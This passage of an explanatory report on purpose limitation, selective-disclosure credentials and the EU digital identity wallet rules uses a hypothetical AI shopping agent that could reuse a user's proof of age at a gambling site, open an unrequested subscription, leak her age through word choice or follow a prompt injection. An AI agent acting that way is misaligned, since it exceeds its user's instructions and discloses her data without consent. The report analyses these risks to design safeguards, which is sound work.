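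Mixed motives cause more trouble. The 2011 report describes a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give in Washington. He would rather drive to either city, but he has to fly to reach both in time. One possible test is whether he would still have taken each flight without the other engagement. He would not, so both flights appear to serve both purposes, and the lecture's organisers seem to owe him the fare to New York. Tschantz and colleagues find this result counterintuitive but do not have a solution.

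A shopping agent could easily have mixed motives if its provider earned a commission on subscriptions. Tschantz and colleagues say the difficulty of proving ulterior motives is a reason to prohibit conflicts of interest. Maya might be better protected by a provider that takes no money from shops than by an auditor who tries to work out why the agent chose a particular shop.

### Planning without a remembered fact

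If an agent only remembers that Maya is an adult, there may be no disclosure to audit. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extend their method from actions to information. They reason that using a fact means acting differently depending on whether it is true, so an agent forbidden to use a fact should plan as if it did not know whether it is true. They call this simulated ignorance.

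In one example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a third scores 7 with everyone. A network that looks up the visitor's gender first can expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the lookup adds a step, which reduces the score by 10%. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a network that ignores gender can expect only 6 from either targeted advertisement, so it should show the third. If the log shows a lookup followed by a targeted advertisement, the auditor knows that the network did not follow the best plan for a network that ignores gender.

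The auditor adds the agent's observations to the model, merges those that differ only in the forbidden fact, and finds the best plans for the merged model. In Maya's case, the auditor would ask what the agent would have recommended if it could not tell whether she was an adult. The auditor also has to merge observations that give indirect clues to her age, such as the shop's acceptance of her wine order.

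Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of compliance. The stricter one requires the agent to have actually planned in simulated ignorance, which an outside auditor cannot observe. The weaker one requires only that the agent's actions match what an ignorant planner could have done, which leaves a loophole. Suppose there are two equally good versions of the neutral advertisement, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. A planner that didn't know the visitor's gender could have chosen either version, so the network meets the weaker definition. Yet it has used the visitor's gender, and anyone who knows the pattern can infer that gender from the advertisement.

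Maya's agent could reveal her age to another agent in the same way, by choosing between two equally good phrases. Tschantz and colleagues argue that using information like this does not advance the restricted purpose, because both options serve it equally well. That is a reasonable defence of a promise not to use gender for marketing, but it doesn't help Maya if she wants to keep her age from other agents altogether.

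An auditor can look for such patterns by comparing how the network treats women and men. This should be easier with an AI agent than with a human employee, because a company can run the same agent with and without the fact in its memory. The company would need many runs, since a language model can respond differently to the same input.

### Purpose and the norms of a setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from the social setting rather than anyone's plan. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that the way people gather and spread information should fit the norms of the context. A patient expects her doctor, but not her employer, to know her symptoms. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", which means the terms of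 the flow, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "as required by law".

Nissenbaum presumes that a flow is a violation if it breaks the norms of its setting, but she allows for new practices that improve on old norms. She judges these practices by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She also describes two large surveys in which people's expectations of privacy depended on all five parameters. Several benchmarks for language models now use the same parameters.

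In the wine order, Maya is the subject, her agent is the sender, the shop is the recipient, and the over-18 flag is the information. The terms are that the shop needs the flag to sell her alcohol lawfully. If the agent sends her birth date instead, the type of information changes, and the flow no longer fits the norm. If it sends the flag to the gambling site, the recipient changes, but gamblers routinely prove their age to such sites, so the flow is wrong only because Maya isn't trying to gamble.

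The subscription is even harder to distinguish, because all five parameters can match the bottle's. The flow breaks a norm only if the norm's terms include a condition such as "for an order that Maya asked for". That condition is itself a purpose restriction, so software still has to check what she asked for.

Contextual integrity does differ from purpose limitation in that it appeals to the purposes of a social setting, such as relieving pain in health care, rather than those of a company or a customer. A provider therefore can't make a flow of information appropriate by writing a broader statement of its own purposes. Consent doesn't settle the matter either, because it is only one possible transmission principle.

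The theory also concerns how information moves, whereas purpose limitation covers what anyone does with it afterwards. If the agent keeps "Maya is an adult" in its own notes and uses it for a new task, arguably no information has flowed. Nissenbaum writes that Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the planning work, has urged her to add a parameter for use. She is "increasingly persuaded", because a company can acquire another company's data by taking it over, even where the two could not have shared that data.

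Norms are also weakest where a practice is new. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they often represent a settled compromise between interests. People have hardly had time to agree on what an agent may tell a wine shop. She accepts that many new practices have no useful precedent but says evaluators can still assess their information flows directly. A regulator or a designer could do this for agents, but they would have to do it before a request reaches the wallet.

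### Stand-ins for purpose

Working systems mostly check conditions that tend to accompany a purpose. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes that a business agent's authority include limits the other party's software can evaluate, such as approved recipients, time windows and restrictions on disclosure. Spending limits can cover totals as well as single orders, as in one example where an agent may spend up to $2,000 per order but no more than $50,000 in a week.

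Maya's errand translates into six such limits.

| Limit | Maya's version | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | This shop | Wrong recipient | A subscription at the same shop |
| Action | A single order of wine | Wrong task | A single order for the wrong wine |
| Attributes | Over-18 flag only | Excess data | Misuse of the flag itself |
| Amount | 40 euros in total | Subscription payments beyond 40 euros | The first two payments of 15 euros a month |
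| Time | Until Friday | Showing the proof next week | A subscription opened on Thursday |
| Number of uses | One presentation | A second presentation, to anyone | A first presentation to the gambling site |

None of them catches a remembered fact, because they apply only when the agent presents a proof or places an order.

For each limit, someone must also be able to see whether the agent has exceeded it. The wallet can check the recipient, the attributes, the date and the number of presentations. The shop or the payment provider can check the amount. Only the action limit directly addresses the subscription, and the wallet usually cannot check that limit because it receives the same request for proof of age before either order. The shop can check it if someone tells the shop what Maya allowed.

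The limits can be too strict as well as too loose. If the bottle costs 41 euros, or the shop has sold out but its sister shop has it in stock, the limits block an order that Maya would have been happy with, and the agent has to ask her.

An agent that stays within all six limits can still act for the wrong reason. For example, it might choose a bottle because the agent's provider earns a commission on it. Tschantz and colleagues think motives matter little when an agent does exactly what an honest one would have done. Maya may disagree if there was a better bottle at the same price, but her proof of age would have gone only where she intended.

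### Machine-readable terms

If Maya wants the shop to apply her limits, her wallet has to express them in a form the shop's software can read. An early attempt at such a language was W3C's Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Websites could publish their purposes, recipients and retention periods in a standard format, and software could compare these with a user's preferences. Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2002 that critics objected that P3P had no way to make websites keep their promises.

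W3C's Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can express permissions, prohibitions and duties. A policy can restrict an action by purpose, recipient, date or number of uses, so it can state most of the limits in the table. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a W3C community group, supplies standard terms for describing how organisations process personal data, including a hierarchy of purposes similar to the tree of Byun and colleagues. A shared vocabulary helps two organisations mean the same thing by "marketing", but it doesn't show that either is being truthful about its purpose.

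W3C's data model for credentials also has an optional field for terms of use. An issuer can use it to limit a credential to age-restricted sales, for example. A holder can put terms in a presentation, so Maya's wallet could add "for one order of wine; delete after the sale". If the wallet's signature covers these terms, the agent cannot remove them without invalidating the signature. But the shop can verify the signature without reading the terms. Under the data model, a recipient that disregards the terms is responsible for doing so and might be legally liable.

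For the terms to have any effect, the shop's software must recognise the vocabulary, reject terms it cannot interpret, and compare the terms with the order before accepting the proof. After the sale, it must apply the restrictions to its own databases and to any company that receives the data, and delete the flag on time. Maya or a regulator also needs a way to check whether the shop complied. A shop has little commercial reason to build all this for one customer's terms, and may prefer to refuse the presentation.

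ODRL does not do this work for the shop. Lee and Lee explain that it only declares duties, such as deleting data after thirty days, and its specification assigns nobody to carry them out. In the data-exchange software they examined, a component called a connector allows or blocks a transfer but does not change its contents. Organisations fulfil their duties because they have signed contracts and can be sued, but an agent is not a party to the contract.

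Lee and Lee compared a duty written in a model's prompt with one that software enforced when the model called a tool. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases with the prompt alone and in none with the software. But the software protected only the fields the policy named, and values elsewhere in the data got through in all seven tests. In the same way, a filter on Maya's birth-date field would miss a delivery note that mentions her fortieth birthday.

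## Does selective disclosure stop an agent from reusing a credential?

Selective disclosure lets a wallet show some attributes of a credential and hide the rest, so Maya can prove to the wine shop that she is over 18 without revealing her birth date or address. This protects her from a shop that wants to know more. But the holder still chooses what to show and to whom, so the technique does little to restrict an agent that makes those choices.

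### Maya's credential as a list of hashes

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a format called SD-JWT. It builds on the JSON Web Token, a small signed text file that websites already use for logins. The issuer signs a list of hashes in place of the attributes. A hash is a short string computed from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash.

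For Maya's credential, the process has four steps:

1. The issuer generates a random value, called a salt, for each attribute.
2. It joins each salt to the attribute's name and value, and hashes the result.
3. It shuffles the hashes, adds its own name, an expiry date and the public key of Maya's wallet, and signs the whole file.
4. It sends the wallet the signed file together with all the salts, names and values.

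For the wine purchase, the wallet sends the shop the signed file, plus the salt, name and value of the over-18 flag. The table shows the result, with invented and shortened salts and hashes.

| Attribute | What the wallet stores | What the issuer signs | What the shop receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 7Qf2…, birth_date, 1986-05-14 | A91c… | A91c… |
| Address | mX40…, address, 12 Mill Lane | 5d0E… | 5d0E… |
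| Over-18 flag | Lr8w…, over_18, true | e77B… | e77B…, and Lr8w…, over_18, true |

The shop hashes the flag's salt, name and value and looks for the result in the signed list. If it finds a match and the issuer's signature is valid, it knows the issuer vouched for the flag. It can't read anything from the other two hashes.

Without the salts, the shop could guess the hidden attributes. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost at once. Fett and colleagues recommend 128 random bits for each salt, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

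The shop learns slightly more than the flag. It sees who issued the credential and when it expires, and it can count the attributes Maya has withheld unless the issuer added decoy hashes to the list. Even an expiry date can identify a person. Low Entropy describes a hypothetical licensing office that issued only one licence on a particular day, which would make that licence's expiry date unique.

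This arrangement stops the shop from taking excess data, but the agent can still disclose Maya's birth date, because the wallet has the salt for it and whoever controls the wallet can send it. Under the standard, holders are not supposed to send what they don't want to reveal, but an agent may not comply. A credential that contains only the over-18 flag would be safer, because the agent would have no birth date to disclose, but Maya would then need a separate credential for each fact she might want to prove.

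### A fresh signature for any verifier

Salts and hashes alone would let the wine shop send Maya's proof to the gambling site and pose as her. Key binding uses the wallet's private key to prevent this. At each presentation, the wallet signs a short statement that contains the time and three other items:

- the name of the verifier, such as its web address;
- a fresh random number, which the verifier has usually just sent;
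- a hash of the signed file and the attributes the wallet has chosen to reveal.

If the shop replays the proof to the gambling site, the name in it is wrong. If a thief replays it to the same shop a week later, the random number is wrong. If someone adds or removes an attribute in transit, the hash no longer matches. An agent that only carries the presentation from the wallet to the shop therefore cannot change it or use it anywhere else.

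These protections work only if verifiers require key binding, which is optional in SD-JWT. A dishonest shop could remove the wallet's key-binding statement and forward the rest to a site that doesn't ask for one. Fett and colleagues require each verifier to decide beforehand whether it needs key binding, because a verifier that let the presenter decide would accept the stripped version too.

None of this restricts an agent that controls the key. When the gambling site asks for proof of age, the agent puts the site's name in the statement, copies in the random number the site just sent, and signs. Every check succeeds because the signer chooses the name in the statement. Key binding stops the shop from replaying Maya's proof, but the agent can make a new one.

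This gap is easy to miss in the standard because Fett and colleagues use "holder" for the user, her hardware and software, or both. An agent in charge of the wallet therefore counts as part of the holder. They write that the signature assures the verifier that the attributes are the ones "the Holder intended to send", but it cannot assure the verifier that Maya herself intended to send them.

The agent can use the credential for the wrong task in the same way. The shop's subscription page sends a new random number, and the agent signs a new statement addressed to the same shop. Wallet software could add a description of the order to the statement, but this would help only if the shop checked it, as with the terms of use in W3C's data model. SD-JWT allows extra fields, but Fett and colleagues advise against adding them without a compelling reason because they can make it harder for different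 companies' software to work together. The wallet would also have to get Maya's instructions from a source the agent can't alter.

### What other formats reveal

*Digital identity wallets* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, concentrates on three risks: poor wallet security, over-disclosure to verifiers, and the linking of a person's transactions to build a profile. Selective disclosure reduces over-disclosure but doesn't prevent linking, because the hashes, the wallet's public key and the issuer's signature are the same every time the wallet shows the same credential. Two shops that compare records can see that they have dealt with the same person, and the issuer can tell them who she is.

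Mobile driving licences have this weakness too. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, also uses salted hashes, in a file format called mdoc. The standard was designed for face-to-face checks, such as showing a phone to a police officer, and a 2024 standard extended it to websites.

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoid the problem. The issuer signs all of Maya's attributes with a single signature, which the wallet never shows to anyone. Instead, the wallet computes a new proof for each verifier that it has a valid signature on attributes that include the over-18 flag. The proofs share no identifying number, so the shops can't link them by comparing them.

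The BBS proof is one kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. More general kinds can start from a credential with an ordinary signature. Maya's wallet could prove that a recognised issuer signed a credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago, and that the key named in the credential has just signed the shop's random number. The shop would see neither the birth date nor the credential. The proof can also hide which of several issuers signed it. Low Entropy explains that this might matter because someone who uses an Estonian credential in Portugal could stand out by that fact alone.

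| Format | What the shop learns | Can two shops link Maya's visits through it? | Can a shop and the issuer identify her through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT or mdoc, reused | The flag, the issuer and the expiry date | Yes | Yes |
| SD-JWT or mdoc, a new one for each visit | The same | No, if the dates are common enough | Yes |
| BBS proof | The flag and the issuer | No | No |
| General zero-knowledge proof | That she is over 18, and the issuer unless the proof hides it | No | No |

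These differences matter less for a wine delivery, where the shop needs Maya's name and address anyway, than on a website that delivers nothing and has no other reason to know who she is.

Researchers have worked on such anonymous credentials for about 25 years, but few products use them. The EDPS attributes this partly to hardware, because the security chips in ordinary phones don't support some of the necessary signatures. General proofs avoid that problem but can need a lot of computing power, and many of the proposals lack agreed standards. The EU Digital Identity Wallet, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026, relies on the mdoc standards. The EDPS wanted the wallet to include stronger privacy technology from the start, even if that delayed the launch, or at least to have a design that would allow adding it soon.

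In all four rows of the table, anyone who can operate the wallet, including the agent, can make another valid presentation. The EDPS recommends tying credentials to one device and protecting it with biometric checks, but these measures don't restrict an agent that Maya has given access.

The format also doesn't stop an agent from remembering a fact it has learned. A wallet can encrypt a presentation so that only the shop can read it, which would hide Maya's address from an agent that delivers the presentation. But the agent could still infer that she is an adult because the shop accepted the order.

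### The EU age-verification app

The European Commission has used several of these techniques in an age-verification app. In July 2025, it released a blueprint with specifications and open-source software for countries to adapt. According to the Commission's project page, a second version released that October let people create a proof of age from a passport or identity card. The app tells a website only whether the user meets an age threshold.

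EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the tool's specifications only recommended zero-knowledge proofs. Under those specifications, apps and websites "SHOULD" support the proofs, whereas issuers "SHALL" support batches of ordinary credentials. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, a later revision, in August 2026, made zero-knowledge proof the mandatory way to present a proof of age, with a plain mdoc as the fallback. Part of EDRi's objection still applies when an app uses the fallback, because a plain mdoc contains the identifiers that a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

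The software has lagged behind the specifications. In April 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android phones but not on iPhones. iPhone users would instead receive a batch of single-use age tokens and have to verify their age again after using them all.

France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system in their national wallets during 2026. The rules for approving providers come from a European Commission recommendation of 29 April, and the Commission's *Threat Model* describes the details of those rules as still under development. Demand for the app could grow quickly. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reported in September that the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and use the app to check ages.

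If Maya's agent could operate this app, it would have no excess data to give away, because the app doesn't store or share her birth date or address. But the agent could still send a proof to the wrong recipient, since the gambling site could ask for the same proof as the wine shop and get it. The older batches limited the agent by accident, because they ran out and Maya then had to verify her age again. Zero-knowledge proofs protect her better from websites but remove that limit, since each proof takes little computing and the agent can make any number of them from one credential.

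### Credentials that run out

Single-use credentials are mainly meant to stop verifiers from linking a holder's presentations, rather than to limit the holder. The issuer makes a batch of credentials with the same attributes, and the wallet shows a different one to each verifier. Fett and colleagues require a new wallet key and new salts for every credential in the batch. The issuer must also randomise the dates or round them, for example to the start of the day, so that they don't reveal which credentials came from the same batch.

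Nothing in such a credential stops the wallet from showing it twice. The wallet is supposed to discard it after use, but an agent that controls the wallet might not. The wine shop could recognise a credential it had already seen, but if the agent then showed that credential to the gambling site, the site would have no record of the earlier use. Even if the agent follows the rule, it can use a batch of thirty credentials to give valid proofs to thirty different websites.

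Verifiers could enforce single use only by checking a shared list of used credentials before accepting one. If Maya's wallet then contained only one credential, an agent that used it at the gambling site could not buy the wine. She would at least find out that something had gone wrong when the wine didn't arrive. However, a failed payment or a crashed web page could also use up her only credential.

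Anonymous credentials can include a limit on the number of showings without making every showing traceable. In a typical design, the wallet has a secret number k that the issuer has certified without being able to recognise it later. At each showing, the wallet computes a tag

t = F(k, verifier, day, i)

where F is a function whose outputs look random and i is a counter from 1 to N. The wallet sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the certified secret and a counter within the limit. If N is 3, the wallet can produce only three different tags for that verifier on that day. A fourth showing has to repeat one of them.

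A verifier that keeps a list of tags can detect when a wallet exceeds its limit, because the wallet then repeats a tag. Tags within the limit look unrelated to each other. Low Entropy suggests a limit of three alcohol purchases a day and seven a week. It adds that this approach detects overuse but does not prevent it, since the wallet can still produce the repeated tag. A verifier that checks its list before accepting an order can refuse it, but one that checks at the end of the week will already have accepted it.

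The inputs to F determine which misuses the limit affects. If they include the verifier's name, as in the formula, the wine shop can notice an extra presentation for a subscription, but the gambling site starts a new count. If the designer leaves the name out, the limit covers all verifiers together, and they need a shared list to enforce it. Even then, the agent can use Maya's allowed presentations at the gambling site or for the subscription.

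### Credentials for one named shop

The issuer can address this more directly by putting the shop's name in the part of the credential it signs. SD-JWT already has a field for the intended audience, and Fett and colleagues list it among the details a verifier should treat as critical to a credential's validity. If Maya's credential names only the wine shop, the agent can still sign a fresh statement addressed to the gambling site. But the gambling site will see that the issuer meant the credential for the wine shop, and the agent can't change the issuer's signature.

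This is the only design discussed so far that can stop a credential from being used with the wrong recipient when the agent controls the key. It relies on the gambling site to check the field and refuse the credential. The agent can still send the credential and the site can still read it, so a dishonest site can get Maya's birth date.

If the agent can request a new credential at any time, it can request one that names the gambling site. Maya's protection then depends on whether the issuer requires her approval, such as a fingerprint check on her phone, before issuing each credential.

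Naming the shop tells the issuer where Maya goes. A government agency that issued her proofs of age would have a dated list of the wine shops, dating sites and clinics for which she requested one. Wallets were meant to end this kind of surveillance. When someone logs in to a website through a large identity provider, the provider learns about each visit, and the EDPS considers the wallet's main advantage to be that it removes the provider from the transaction. EU law says that after issuing attributes, issuers must not be able to obtain data about how people use them, unless the user explicitly agrees. An issuer that asks for the shop's name obtains it before issuing the credential, so it might comply with the law's wording while defeating its purpose.

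Blind issuance can keep the name from the issuer. The cryptographer David Chaum laid the foundations for it, and a simple version uses the RSA signature scheme. The issuer publishes a large number n and an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d secret. Maya's wallet then obtains a token as follows:

1. It writes a token that names the wine shop and hashes it to get a number m.
2. It picks a random number r and sends the issuer m × rᵉ (mod n).
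3. The issuer confirms that Maya is an adult, raises the number it received to the power d, and returns mᵈ × r (mod n).
4. The wallet divides by r, which leaves mᵈ (mod n), a valid signature on the token.

The shop raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is m. Multiplying by rᵉ hides m from the issuer, so the issuer can't recognise the token if the shop later shows it. Practical versions add formatting to the hash to prevent forgery.

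Privacy Pass, a system that websites use to check visitors without identifying them, issues tokens blindly. Low Entropy presents it as a credible alternative for narrow purposes such as age checks, with a separate issuing key for each age threshold. The issuer must use the same key for everyone at a given threshold, because a key used only for Maya would identify her tokens. One party, the attester, can establish that Maya is an adult, while a separate issuer only makes the tokens. The system's specification for websites lets a site put its own name in the request, and the token then includes a hash of that request. A token can therefore be valid for only one shop without the issuer knowing which one.

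But an issuer that can't see the shop's name can't object to it. If the agent controls the request, it can write a token for the gambling site and the issuer will sign it blindly. Showing the issuer the name gives Maya an outside check on her agent but reduces her privacy. To get both, a component that the agent doesn't control must compare the name with Maya's instructions before the name is hidden from the issuer. The obvious place for that component is the wallet on her own device. The wallet's rules then determine whether the name is allowed, and the cryptography enforces that decision.

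### Detecting reuse when visits cannot be linked

The EDPS argues that unlinkability supports purpose limitation, since companies that can't connect Maya's visits can't combine them into a profile for some new use. But unlinkability can also hide an agent's misuse of her credential. If the agent proved her age to the gambling site with the same ordinary SD-JWT it had used at the wine shop, an investigator with both sites' records would find the same wallet key in each, and the issuer could confirm that the credential was Maya's. If the agent had used zero-knowledge proofs, the investigator could learn only that two adults, or one adult twice, had passed an age check.

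Low Entropy accepts that linking is sometimes useful, for instance to find out who abused a system that logs only the presentations it receives. The EDPS similarly allows linking in fraud investigations, provided investigators link the transactions first and identify the person only if they need to.

As a compromise, the wallet can derive a lasting pseudonym from a secret and the verifier's name, so the wine shop always sees one pseudonym for Maya and the gambling site sees another. The wine shop could then notice that the customer who bought a single bottle an hour ago was now opening a subscription, and ask for confirmation. The two sites still couldn't connect their records, so pseudonyms wouldn't reveal that the agent had presented the credential to the wrong recipient.

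Maya may be in the best position to notice the reuse. EU law requires the EU wallet to give its user a dashboard of every transaction, showing who received which data. The gambling site would stand out on it. The subscription would appear, at most, as a second proof of age to a shop she had chosen, and the entry wouldn't show what the agent had ordered. The dashboard also wouldn't record anything the agent did outside the wallet, such as using a copied credential or a remembered fact.

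### How well people judge requests

Since most of these designs depend on Maya's approval, it matters how carefully people give it. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026) tested this before the EU wallet was available. They first asked 1,035 people in Germany, France and Italy, along with 27 experts in law, cybersecurity, policy and ethics, which of 14 credentials they would disclose to various websites. They then showed 1,002 other respondents 20 simulated requests each and asked whether they would accept. Three of the researchers had classified the requests as justified, unjustified or uncertain, and the experts' answers mostly agreed with these classifications.

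In the survey, about 20% said they would give their official ID to a news website, and about 9% would give it to a search engine. People were less careful when they faced a request in the simulation. Almost nobody in the survey would have disclosed medical records to LinkedIn, but about 31% of those who saw LinkedIn ask for them in the simulation agreed. About a third of respondents were willing to give shopping sites a credential that confirmed their bank account, and comments suggested that many mistakenly thought they could pay with it.

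The researchers also tested an assistant that showed what experts or other users recommended for that type of website. With expert recommendations, the rate of mistakes fell from about 15% to about 7%. The advice had little effect when it showed a narrow majority of 51% to 55%, and wrong advice led some people to make more mistakes.

These figures don't transfer directly to Maya. The participants risked no real data, and they saw whole credentials because Zingg and colleagues left out selective disclosure to keep the study simple. Someone who shares only an over-18 flag has less to lose from a mistake. The participants also had no errand in mind. Maya knows she asked for wine, so a request from a gambling site would probably surprise her if she reads it.

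When websites gave a detailed reason for an unjustified request, acceptance rose from about 16% to about 22% among people without the assistant. This matters for agents because one that has misread its task or followed a prompt injection could supply a detailed and plausible reason of its own. But Zingg and colleagues found no plan to let websites display any purpose in the EU wallet, so Maya's phone would show her the same message for the bottle and for the subscription.

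## Who checks what the receiving service asks for?

EU law requires a website to declare in advance what it will ask for and why, even if it cannot explain each request in the EU wallet. A wallet can compare each request with that declaration. If the wine shop has declared only the over-18 flag and then also asks for Maya's birth date, her wallet can warn her.

The duty comes from the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's digital identity law, which also created the wallet. Article 5b(3) forbids verifiers from requesting any data beyond what they registered. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out how registration works. It applies from 24 December 2026, and the Commission amended it before that date.

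### The register and the two certificates

Each member state keeps at least one public register of the verifiers established there. The wine shop must give its name, official identifiers and contact details, and describe its service. For each "intended use", it lists the attributes it will request and explains what it will do with them. Anyone can search the register without logging in, so a journalist could look up which wine shops ask for birth dates. Registrars keep the records for ten years.

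The shop then receives an access certificate and a registration certificate. The access certificate proves who the shop is. It comes with a private key that the shop uses to sign its requests, so a wallet can tell they are genuine. The registration certificate is a signed statement of what the shop has declared, and has no key of its own.

The two certificates therefore have to be linked, or the shop could attach a bank's registration certificate, which might cover far more data. ETSI's *Relying party attributes supporting EUDI Wallet user's authorization decisions* (2026), a technical specification from a European standards body, requires both certificates to contain the same official identifier, such as a company number. The provider must confirm the match before issuing the registration certificate.

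The shop sends its certificates with each request. According to *Wallet-Relying Party Authentication*, the German interior ministry's (BMI) description of its wallet architecture, this lets the wallet check them offline. It also keeps registrars from tracking people, which they could do if wallets looked up each shop in the register.

### When the shop asks for a birth date

Suppose the shop has registered one intended use, "age check for the sale of alcohol", and one attribute, the over-18 flag. It now asks for the flag and the birth date. Under the German design, the wallet does the following:

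1. It checks that the access certificate comes from a trusted provider, that nobody has revoked it, and that the shop is in a recognised register.
2. It checks that the registration certificate is valid.
3. It compares the attributes in the request with those in the registration certificate.
4. It shows Maya the shop's identity and purpose, along with any warning, and asks for her consent.

The request passes the third step only if the certificate lists every requested attribute. It doesn't list the birth date, so the wallet reports "over-asking". Maya can refuse, but she can also consent, because the regulation requires wallet providers only to inform users about an excessive request.

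A registrar may suspend or cancel the shop's registration for asking for too much data, after weighing users' rights against the disruption this would cause. The certificate providers then revoke the shop's certificates, so it can no longer identify itself to EU wallets. This is a serious penalty for a shop that depends on age checks, but some customers may have already handed over their birth dates by then.

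In formal comments on the amendments, EDPS (2026) repeated an earlier recommendation that wallets detect and block excessive requests automatically. Blocking would take the choice away from Maya, who might want to give her birth date in return for a birthday discount. But Article 5b(3) prohibits the request whether or not she would agree to it, and if the shop has only forgotten to update its entry, it can correct the entry and ask again.

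The case for blocking is stronger when an agent is involved. A warning protects Maya only if someone reads it and acts on it. If she has let the agent answer the wallet's questions, the warning is just more text for a language model to interpret. A block would work regardless of how the model interpreted it.

### Who checks the declaration

The wallet checks the shop's request against the shop's declaration, but nobody has to approve that declaration first. In July 2026, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1730 added a rule that when a verifier, such as the shop, submits its service description, attribute list and intended uses, registrars collect them for transparency only. Registrars verify the shop's name and identifiers, but they may not require it to get prior authorisation for the data it wants. A shop could therefore register birth dates and home addresses for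 "improving customer service", receive its certificate automatically, and request all that data without triggering a warning.

Such a shop could still be breaking data-protection law, and a registrar could act later. Under the 2025 regulation, breaches such as a verifier's failure to keep its list of attributes to a minimum can justify suspension. To find such a breach, somebody must be able to judge from the register what the shop needs. The EDPS asked for descriptions specific enough to show whether each attribute is necessary and proportionate (EDPS, 2025), and repeated the request in April 2026.

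In the preamble to the 2025 regulation, the Commission justifies a light procedure by saying that registration is meant to build trust through transparency and that the process should be cost-effective and proportionate to risk. This is reasonable for a wine shop that wants an over-18 flag, since checking every small seller in advance would be slow and expensive. It is less convincing for a service that wants medical records. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a submission to the German parliament for the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) found that Germany's wallet bill lacks essential safeguards. They first discuss a risk-based approach to approving uses.

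Critics have focused more on the registration certificates. In 2024, epicenter.works complained that nothing in the wallet's technical framework stopped companies from asking for too much, Leisegang reported in *A wallet full of loopholes*. The Commission's first draft of the registration rules let member states choose whether to issue the certificates. After protests, the Commission made them compulsory, but the final version of May 2025 made them optional again.

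epicenter.works' *Analysis and Amendments to the Implementing Acts 4* (2026), published in March, explained how a company could exploit the option. It could establish itself in a country that issued no certificates, and its excessive requests would then trigger no warning. An open letter published by AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, gave the example of an age-verification service in such a country. The service needs only a person's age, but it could discreetly ask for the legal identity of all its users or just a few of them.

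The July amendment closed this gap on paper. Every member state must now authorise at least one provider of registration certificates, and providers must issue the certificates automatically after registration. The Commission says it wants wallets to be able to check that a request falls within the registered use, but it did not adopt the EDPS's proposal for blocking.

Wallets don't have to perform the check until 11 August 2028, because a companion regulation, 2026/1731, postpones the requirement. According to its preamble, reproduced by the Norwegian legal database Europalov (2026), member states, certificate providers and wallet providers need the time. For almost twenty months after the registration rules start to apply, Maya's wallet could lawfully skip the check that would catch the request for her birth date.

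A wallet could do the check sooner. ETSI's March specification still treats the certificates as optional, and it has the wallet fetch the same information from the national register when a certificate is missing. This lookup brings back the tracking risk that the German design avoids. The specification may change again, since Boldrin's *Trust the Verifier* lists a full European standard on the same subject as work in progress.

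### An agent between the wallet and the shop

The registration rules describe users, verifiers and intermediaries that act for verifiers. Maya's agent could resemble any of these, depending on how its provider builds it.

If the provider asks Maya's wallet for the over-18 flag for its own service, for example to open an adult account, it is a verifier and must register. The same is probably true if it collects the flag to pass on to shops. The wallet would then check the request against the provider's registration and would never see the shop's registration. A provider that had registered "shopping on the user's behalf" could forward the flag to the gambling site, and Maya would get no warning. A careful site would reject the forwarded proof because the wallet's signature would name the provider as the recipient, but a site that relied on the provider's statement of her age would not catch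 this.

An intermediary, such as an age-checking company working for the wine shop, stands between the wallet and a verifier. It uses its own access certificate and a registration certificate that identifies both companies, and the German wallet shows both to the user. The eIDAS Regulation forbids intermediaries from storing the content of transactions. Maya would benefit if her agent had to follow these rules, since she would see which shop was asking and the agent could not lawfully keep the result of the age check. But unlike an intermediary, which works for the verifier, her agent works for her.

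The existing rules are easiest to apply if the agent is treated as a tool on Maya's side, like a web browser. It carries the shop's signed request to the wallet and brings back the answer. *Annex 2* of the EU wallet's Architecture and Reference Framework, in its 2025 edition, requires the wallet to show the user who is asking and for which attributes, and to get the user's authorisation before presenting them. Version 3 of the framework adds shared test cases to check whether wallets meet the functional requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*.

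The annex imposes no requirements on users, however. If Maya gives the agent her PIN and it approves requests in her name, the wallet will treat the agent's approval as hers. The framework regulates the wallet and the verifier but has no rules for software that acts as the user.

The agent might instead act openly as Maya's representative. The eIDAS Regulation defines a user as a natural or legal person, or a natural person who represents someone else, as a director represents a company. An AI agent is not a natural person, so it cannot be a representative in this sense. The regulation also requires that users be able to share their data under their "sole control".

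Read strictly, the regulation requires Maya to approve each presentation herself. A looser reading would also count instructions she gives in advance as control, much as someone who sets up a standing order controls the later payments. A wallet could then answer an agent's requests within limits she had already approved, but the regulation does not clearly support this reading.

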